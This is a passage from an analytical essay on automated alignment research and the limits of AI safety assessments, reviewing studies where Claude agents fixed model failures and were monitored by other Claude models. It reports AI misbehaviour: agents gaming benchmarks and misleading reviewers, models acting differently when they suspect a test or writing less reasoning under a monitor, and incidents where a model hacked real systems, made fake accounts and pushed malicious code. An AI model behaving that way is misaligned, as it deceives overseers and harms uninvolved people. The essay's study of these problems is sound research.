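This objection is right about most individual studies, but it doesn't fully apply to the safety assessment. Even *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which reports success on measurable problems, calls its tests only proxies for misbehaviour in use. It also didn't check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. The prediction about Bob draws on long experience of people who behaved decently before and after someone handed them a knife. There is no such record for a model with abilities that no earlier model had. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence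 into one accurate estimate of risk.

The crystal and MRI examples show that a proxy can mislead people even when it is calculated correctly. GNoME's energies were often accurate for ordered crystals that would probably never form. MRI scans containing false blood vessels had high similarity scores because the scores were averaged over the whole image. Radiologists usually preferred the finalist with the highest score, so the scores were informative about ordinary quality, but people assessing safety have to worry about rare failures that barely change an average.

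### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, people immediately recognise a bus in a picture, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes the picture show one. A *hard-to-supervise task* lacks clear criteria and is also prone to systematic errors of human judgement. Asking more people averages out random errors but not systematic ones, because the people all share the same bias.

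Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence. They changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Some tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to an ordinary one, or choosing which lines of research to fund. Tasks that look mechanical can also require such judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose what counts as bad, build a situation that might provoke it, interpret the model's response and decide which results to report.

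Carlsmith points out, however, that biologists and physicists also make fuzzy judgements, such as whether an experiment was interesting and how to interpret it, yet their fields have made clear progress and their experts agree on a great deal. The standard for AI research could also be lower than certainty, because a company that wants to automate the work of top human experts only needs to recognise research as good as theirs.

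That lower standard is still hard to meet in the areas that matter most. Carlsmith considers the human record on conceptual questions weak, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so it isn't obvious whose judgement the AI should match.

Engineers could turn part of the assessment into a measurement by listing the situations that matter, recording which ones they have tested, and adding to the list whenever a new kind of failure appears. This would be better than a vague impression that the testing was thorough. But it wouldn't show that the tests predict how a model behaves in other situations, and nobody would know when the list was complete.

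In the crystal cases, qualified researchers and peer reviewers missed errors that outside specialists could explain exactly. The task was hard to supervise for some people and manageable for others. The cases therefore show that competent teams misjudge evidence, which is a weaker claim than the premise Bowkis and colleagues need. In alignment, though, there may be no equivalent specialists to consult.

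### Mistakes that survive approval

When people reward an agent for research that looks correct to them, the agent learns to avoid the errors they notice but has no such reason to avoid the ones they miss. In the example of the 100 draft results, where the check was automatic, training likewise raised the share of flawed drafts among those that passed.

Bowkis and colleagues add several reasons why the remaining errors may be harder to find than a human researcher's. An agent may make mistakes that a person would never make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Future alignment methods may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Agents may also begin to design alignment metrics, and a flaw in one metric would then affect every later study that optimised against it.

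Current models make errors that would be dangerous in a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, though both models are already old. The developers caught this behaviour and published the figures, so the tests show that models cheat under pressure, but not that reviewers fail to notice.

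Human researchers also want approval, from referees, employers and funders, and their published errors are also the ones that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only a difference of degree, because developers optimise agents for approval more directly than anyone optimises a person. Carlsmith adds that people often have good reason to believe a colleague is sincerely trying to do good research, which makes up for some weaknesses in their review of the work. They have less evidence that an AI is sincerely trying.

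Carlsmith is more hopeful about the commercial incentives. An AI that flatters its users or games its tests also causes problems in drug research and software development, so companies have reasons besides safety to fix it. But the fix might come too late if companies automate the development of more capable models first. Companies can also usually try again after a bad drug candidate or a failed training run.

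There is little direct evidence of how much worse the errors in AI research are. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing safety researchers by giving them faulty work, or a faulty model, without telling them about the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to find subtle ones. The author now thinks this design mostly doesn't work, though a similar one might. For now, the premise rests mainly on reasoning about how training works.

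The crystal and scan cases don't test this argument directly. Developers rewarded the A-Lab's fitting program for matching a curve, but nobody trained GNoME to persuade chemists, and two chemists found problems by reading a small part of its list. The MRI networks are mildly encouraging because they show that training on an imperfect target can improve what the target stands for, at least for a while. Developers trained most of these networks on the similarity score, and the highest-scoring images usually also looked best to radiologists.

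### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper behind an assessment is sound on its own terms, someone can still combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the "persona selection model", which is roughly the idea that training picks out one of many characters that a model has learned from text. If that idea is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

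Their example has no numbers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone studies it. A paper reports a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is safe, and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. Each reassuring paper then divides the odds of danger by three. After ten independent ones,

odds of danger = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

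which is a probability of about 0.0004%, or one in 240,000.

Now suppose that the papers share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten come out reassuring whatever the model is like. Then

P(ten reassuring papers | dangerous) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

P(ten reassuring papers | safe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414

odds of danger = 0.25 × 0.100 / 0.414 ≈ 0.060

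The probability of danger is about 6%, more than 13,000 times the first estimate. A company that treated the papers as independent would confidently release the model while greatly underestimating the risk, even though every paper had reported its own results correctly.

More papers don't help for long.

| Papers, all reassuring | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with the shared assumption |
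|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 5.7% |
| 20 | practically zero | 10.7% |

The last column falls and then rises. Even a safe model should produce about one alarming paper in ten, so a long run of only reassuring papers suggests that something is wrong with the tests. Ten reassuring papers out of ten raise the probability that the assumption is false from 10% to about 28%. If it is false, the papers carry no information, and the chance that the model is dangerous remains at its original 20%. The probability that the assumption is false and the model is dangerous is therefore a fifth of 28%, or just under 6%.

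In this example, nine reassuring papers and one alarming one would leave a much lower risk, about 0.009%, because the alarming paper would prove that the tests can detect something. This is partly due to the simplified set-up, in which a false assumption prevents every test from detecting anything. In practice, a false assumption might disable only some of the tests.

The remaining risk depends heavily on how likely the assumption is to be false. If that probability is 1%, the remaining risk is about 0.7%. If it is 0.1%, the risk is about 0.07%, still some 170 times the figure for independent papers. Nobody has a good way to estimate this probability for a real assumption about AI behaviour, and unnoticed assumptions are worse because the calculation leaves them out.

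Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem either. Suppose three tests each miss half of all dangerous models, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent tests would. All three could still miss the same quarter, whereas three independent tests would all miss only an eighth. Correlations can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training, a strategy called *gradient hacking*. Every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

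#### Are human researchers any more independent?

Human research shares assumptions too, as the aether shows. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that AI adds more.

The evidence for that is mixed. AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as human ones in the peer-review study described earlier. But in the anti-missile experiments, the students' programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would, and the AI agents' programs less than four times as often. The two experiments used different numbers of programs, and the agents came from several companies, so the results aren't directly comparable. The students' results do show that people working separately are a poor standard of independence. A laboratory that used a single model for everything would probably have more shared failures than the mixed group of agents did.

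People could also catch a shared error while reviewing the most important results, and then instruct the agents to avoid it. This should work for errors that become visible, but not for assumptions that the reviewers also hold.

Another response is that people know AI-generated research is unreliable and will give it less weight, so thousands of papers would change few minds and the main harm would be wasted effort. But discounting each paper only slows the fall of the risk estimate towards zero. Someone who counts the ten papers as only three would put the risk at 0.9%, still far below 6%, and counting 30 papers as nine would lower it to about 0.001%. If the papers share an assumption, the estimate should stop falling at some point, so a cautious reader would have to decide that no number of similar papers could bring the risk below a certain level.

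The A-Lab's crystals are the strongest support for this premise. The Materials Project lacked disordered compounds, which weakened several of the A-Lab's checks at once, so counting those checks as separate confirmations would have been the ten-paper mistake. But the gap was in a database, not in a model's weights. In the MRI challenge, a classical method with no trained weights lost the same bone spur as the neural networks did. These cases show that errors from shared data and assumptions can pass several checks, and they give little reason to think that switching to another company's model would be enough.

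### When an error shows only after release

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. The A-Lab's correction, for example, took more than two years, but nobody was hurt in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later correction, because an overly optimistic assessment of a model leads a company to release it.

Model releases so far have provided plenty of feedback without a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Companies can also test a model before they release it. Carlsmith agrees that nobody should give a model a real chance to take over the world as a test, but thinks researchers could learn a lot from a powerful model in a sealed environment,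 especially if they only examined its internals.

An incident in July 2026 shows both the value of such tests and their limits. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, as was then normal for these tests, and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

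AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Both organisations investigated, and AISI tightened the security of its tests. This is how trial and error should work, and it counts against any version of the premise in which the first mistake is fatal.

But tests that started at low stakes have affected real systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

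Feedback can also arrive late. One of those four incidents happened in January 2026. In July, Anthropic looked for such incidents by having an AI agent search for test records in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The search missed a set that included the January incident. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator.

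The company then searched 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about gaps in the earlier search, but the wider search could still have missed kinds of misconduct that Claude tends not to recognise, because Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models.

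The premise is therefore too strong for today's models but may well be right for later ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect that methods that work on weaker models may stop working once models surpass people, and a company would have to know in advance which release was the first it had to get right. Carlsmith replies that researchers can study each new generation itself before it has any real opportunity to do serious harm. How much that helps depends on whether the model stays contained.

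MRI is a closer parallel than chemistry. If a hospital skips the full scan and the software erases a lesion, nothing alerts the hospital to the error. It may be discovered only when the patient returns with more advanced disease.

### What crystals and scans leave out

The chemists who corrected the A-Lab could consult X-ray patterns and decades of papers on similar compounds, none of which depended on its predictions. Researchers who doubt an MRI reconstruction can compare it with a full scan. An outsider who doubts a safety assessment could repeat its tests, which would expose fabricated results and faulty code. But the repeated tests would still be proxies, and would share any blind spots the originals had.

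Scientists also know a good deal about what the crystal and MRI methods can't detect. Disorder is a known weakness of the crystal calculations, and the null space describes exactly which changes a scan can't reveal. Nobody can describe nearly as precisely which behaviour a set of honesty tests leaves undetermined, so a company can have many tests and no good way to estimate what all of them miss.

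GNoME and the MRI networks also had narrow tasks. GNoME estimated energies and the MRI networks produced images, so people had to decide what the output meant. A language-model agent may choose the research question, run the experiment, interpret the result and write a persuasive paper about it. A bias in its weights can affect all these steps. By contrast, the A-Lab used separate programs to read diffraction patterns and plan recipes, though they relied on some of the same data.

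A general model has advantages too. A chemist could ask a language model, but not GNoME, whether the atoms in a crystal might be mixed, because the language model has probably learned about disorder from textbooks. Alignment researchers can also copy the system they are studying and run it thousands of times, which no doctor can do with a patient. In these respects, alignment is easier to study than chemistry or medicine.

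### Models that suspect a test

An AI model can change its behaviour in response to signs that someone is testing it, whereas a powder scatters X-rays in the same way whether or not anyone is recording the pattern. This problem lies in the model being studied, so it can arise even when the agents doing the research are honest.

AI companies commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

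*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, says that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to the report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI's researchers told them that a monitor was watching.

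A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains how Anthropic tries to measure the two separately. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to find signs that it regards the situation as a test, and a judge model then scores whether this influenced a real choice. The score was high enough to suggest such an influence in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the change in behaviour. The judge is itself an AI model, so the measurement has some of the problems it is meant to investigate.

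A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated the July incident, but that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

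Suspecting that a situation is simulated could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real person can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the July test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. Otherwise, a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

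Every behavioural test relies on the assumption that a model acts in tests roughly as it does in use. A dangerous model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them could make all ten papers in the earlier example falsely reassuring at once. This could happen whether Claude, another company's model or a person had written or reviewed them, because the misleading evidence would come from the model under study. Measurements of the model's internal activity may help, although Carlsmith warns that a superintelligent model might be able to manipulate those too.

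A model knowing that it is being tested would not be a problem if it behaved the same way regardless, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. For everyday misbehaviour, they can use records of ordinary use. For serious harm, they would need situations in which the model believed it had a real opportunity to cause such harm, and the most convincing way to make it believe that is to give it a real opportunity.

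## Automated alignment research in practice: what checked what

Anthropic has published two large experiments in which Claude agents did alignment research mostly on their own. Both used problems with a numerical score, so they avoided the hard-to-supervise tasks that most worry Bowkis and colleagues. A score doesn't settle questions such as whether the agents cheated, whether a fix works outside the tests, or whether it made the model worse in some other way, and Claude models did much of that checking too.

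### A weak model teaching a stronger one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), worked on a small version of a problem people may face later, that of supervising models more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and gets some of them wrong. The researcher has to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR),

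PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80% (invented figures), a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two researchers.

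A server checked the agents' predictions against stored labels, so a belief shared by all nine copies couldn't make a wrong answer count as right. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become data for choosing between methods. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified those entries.

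Applying the methods to other tasks was a stronger test. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human-tuned methods' score on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The trial may not have used the agents' best method. Anthropic describes the method as their most effective, but the one Wen and colleagues name had scored only 0.78 on the original task. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely. One failed transfer is weak evidence against the whole approach, but no transfer at that scale has succeeded.

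Wen and colleagues also found that testing on questions the agents have never seen doesn't always expose a shortcut. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the separate questions meant to test generalisation, which contained the same patterns.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The next experiment used more tests, designed to be harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known failures in small open models from other developers. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure until progress stalled or 48 hours had passed.

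Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents first surveyed the published research. Each researcher agent then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result and build on it. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures.

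Each failure had three to five *hill-climbing* benchmarks, whose scores the agents tried to raise. On each one,

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the overall result is the geometric mean. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives ∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall result is zero, so an agent can't win by neglecting one of them.

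| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
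| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

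A retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reports the same results more cautiously. It drops "reliably" from the title and describes the methods as "largely" preserving the models' general abilities. The first version claimed that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The new version gives that role to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models score some of them.

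Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, but no outside group appears to have published a replication of either by early December 2026.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

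The people couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would raise it. The scoring rule was also harsh on single attempts, because an idea that fixed most of a problem but left one benchmark unchanged got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues say they take this as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

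A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and people look larger than it is. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap for deception and people closing 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one.

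In Anthropic's experiment, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in 30 pairs of runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, finds that people are still pivotal in directing research agents, mainly in coming up with ideas. The results may be compatible, because all of the agents in Anthropic's experiment could draw on a survey of published human work.

Five agents were also far from equivalent to five independent researchers. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

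### Which checks depended on Claude

The researcher agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Several of the checks relied on that same model or on other Claude models.

| Check | Who or what performed it | Tie to the researcher agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each method's code | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same model |
| Match between the code and its description | A second AI monitor | Probably the same model |
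| Hill-climbing scores | Fixed rules for some benchmarks, language-model judges for others | None for the rules, possible for the judges |
| Held-out benchmark | The same kinds of scoring, on data hidden from the agents | Hidden data, but possibly a related judge |
| General abilities | Fixed answers and rules | None |
| Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and judge | Same family |
| First scan for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5 | Same family |
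| Review of suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same model |
| Quality of the benchmarks | People | None |

The tests on larger models reused the held-out benchmarks and Petri, so they depend on Claude in the same ways. In general, the evidence that the methods improved benchmark scores depends on Claude much less than the evidence that the agents followed the rules.

People inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. They checked whether the answers were right, and whether the responses showed the intended failure rather than confusion about the task. If 10% of a benchmark's answers were wrong, a random sample of 25 would include at least one wrong answer about 93% of the time. If 2% were wrong, the chance would be about 40%. This inspection should therefore catch frequent errors in a benchmark but could easily miss rarer ones.

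### What the hidden benchmark could miss

The operating system kept the held-out data where the agents couldn't read it. This is better than telling them not to look, because it works even if an agent tries to cheat. The held-out benchmarks were still similar to the visible ones, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in a new form. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, so a pass provides little evidence about whether a model would lie when instructed to. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out questions came from a benchmark that the agents were also optimising against, so a flaw in its design could affect both the visible and held-out scores.

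An additional experiment on prompt injection shows how checking a method on only one held-out benchmark can mislead. The agents optimised against one benchmark instead of several, and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others that they hadn't seen, the winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. But it closed 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so anyone who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well.

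Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising against a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmark, but the average change on unseen tests was close to zero. This supports the use of several benchmarks in the main experiment. It also suggests that one held-out benchmark is too few, particularly since the researchers say it is hard to predict which benchmarks will produce a general fix.

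### Losses that passed the capability gate

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so the team tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. This *capability gate* calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score, the range of values consistent with the sampling noise. It rejected a method only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the original model's.

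That is a lenient rule. On 200 questions, a model with 75% accuracy (an invented figure) has an interval that extends

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 6 percentage points

in each direction. Its accuracy therefore has to fall by about 12 points before the two intervals separate. This agrees with the figure given by Chen and colleagues, who say that the gate could miss drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. A standard test of the difference between the scores would have detected a drop of about 8.5 points.

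The winning methods did lose ability within that margin. All ten scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop might be noise, but if training had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because the tests reused the same questions and some methods started from the same model. A real loss is still a much better explanation than chance. Chen and colleagues say that the gate rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that the abilities are unchanged.

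### Claude watching Claude

Before any training, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code to check that it used no benchmark data and no training data from the agent itself or a larger model. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. Reading the code is a substantial check because the code determines what happens in training, regardless of the description. If an agent edited the code after approval, the evaluator would not score the result without a new approval.

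Applying some of these rules still requires judgement, such as deciding whether training examples are too similar to a benchmark. If Opus 4.8's standard for what is acceptable is too lenient, the agent may propose something improper and the monitor may approve it, even without any intent to cheat. The evidence on shared blind spots suggests this is a real risk, though nobody measured it here.

After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcripts in pieces, including the agents' written reasoning, and scored each piece for suspicion. Each run received the score of its most suspicious piece. This is a good choice because an average can hide a single bad step, as it hid the false blood vessels in the MRI scores. Opus 4.8 then read the suspicious runs in full.

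The two models confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. The cheating included exploiting noise in the scores, imitating test material and misleading the AI reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors detected. Assuming no false alarms, the true rate would be 3% if they caught 80% of all cases, and nearly 10% if they caught a quarter. Measuring the share they caught would require runs with known cheating, including kinds that the monitors' instructions don't describe. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases, because Opus 4.8 read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged.

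Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch*, which tested language models on transcripts of automated research, however, concludes that current agents can't locate this kind of cheating well enough.

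Undetected cheating would distort the 2.4% figure more than the main results. To produce a misleading result, a method that gamed the visible benchmarks would also have had to do well on the held-out benchmark and in the Petri audits. Undetected cheating is a greater danger in research where the monitor's approval is most of the evidence.

Selecting for a score doesn't always encourage gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the software around a research agent and kept versions that earned higher grades. On 38 separate tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, the later versions gamed the tests less often. The experiment can't show which rewrites caused the improvement, so it's hard to know whether the same would occur in other projects.

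### Petri as a test

Petri is an open-source tool for auditing AI models, originally from Anthropic. An auditor model receives a short instruction about what to look for, then invents a situation and plays everything in it except the target, which is the model being tested. This includes the user and any software the target tries to use. A judge model then reads the conversation and rates the target's behaviour. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it scored each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10 according to the worst thing the target did.

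In that experiment, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure, and only then audited it with Petri. Because the audits played no part in the selection, they are better evidence than the scores the agents had spent two days raising. The chosen methods made the target models safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

For two failures, the team also audited methods from lower down the rankings.

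| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the Petri audit and the benchmarks broadly agree. The winner closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks, and its audit score moved 86% of the way from the original 8.7 to the ideal 1. On deception, the winner closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only 28% on the audit. The two scales aren't equivalent, and a score for the worst moment in a hostile conversation is hard to bring down, but the benchmarks still suggest much more improvement on deception than the audit does.

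For both failures, nearly all the improvement in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Above the middle, higher benchmark scores may have stopped corresponding to safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues offer other explanations, such as a limit on what small models can learn in half an hour, and consider four methods per failure too few to tell which explanation is right.

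The target models came from other companies, so Sonnet 4.6 wasn't judging its own answers. The choice of situations is the weaker point. Nearly all the methods trained on examples built from templates or programs that a Claude agent designed, and another Claude model wrote the situations for the audit. If both leave out a certain kind of deception, the training won't address it and the audit won't test for it. Comparing the results with those of an auditor from another company would show whether this matters.

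Using the same auditor before and after training removes some of its bias from the comparison. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's developers found its absolute scores unstable but its relative scores informative, and that they found an auditor's own ability limits what it can detect. In the paper's own separate test, one of Petri's scores almost perfectly distinguished ordinary models from versions altered to stop refusing harmful requests. This is encouraging, though such a large difference should be easy to detect. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that results can also depend on the background information the auditor receives.

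### Petri as a target

The team also ran experiments in which the agents tried to improve the Petri score itself, mainly for speed. One set of audits can rate ten failures at once, while the usual approach would have needed 30 to 50 benchmark tests for every trained model.

Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. The average audit score, where lower is better, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. The team had to reject some methods that scored much higher on a combined measure of progress than those it accepted. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the team rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

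A model can look safer just by refusing more, so Chen and colleagues had set a limit on refusals in advance. The limit caused 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and contributed to 84 of the 90 on the larger one. Both winning methods barely passed. The smaller model's winner had a refusal score of 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, and passed only because the bottom of its confidence interval just reached the limit. A search that rewards one quantity and restricts another will tend to end up at the limit. This limit worked because the team had anticipated the problem, and they would not have set one for a side effect they hadn't thought of.

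The final trial came closest to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which one AI helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. Sonnet 5 could design training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours.

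Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. Getting so close in 60 hours is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising this score, and the solution was the best of more than 50 attempts. The 65% is comparable to the benchmark scores in the main experiment, where an 82% improvement in deception shrank to 28% on a test that nobody had optimised against. The trial has no such test, so 65% and 72% could represent a small difference in safety or a large one. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only these ten failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

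They also rejected solutions that made the model show more signs of recognising a test. This is a sensible precaution, but the judge can only look for signs in the conversation, and a model might recognise a test without revealing it.

Newer work tries to make audits harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests ways of making Petri's invented situations more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor continue records of real sessions. When a judge compared each transcript with other real ones, it picked the audits as more realistic 42% of the time and the sessions they came from 43% of the time. In 900 audits, no target model stated outright that it was being evaluated. More realistic audits would make a good score more informative, unless the developer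 had also trained the model against them.

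## Ways to make a check more independent

In Anthropic's experiments, the most trustworthy scores came from stored labels and fixed rules, because these did not depend on Claude's judgement. Researchers have proposed ways to check more work with such labels and rules, and to make the remaining judgements depend less on a single model or company.

### Proofs that a small program can check

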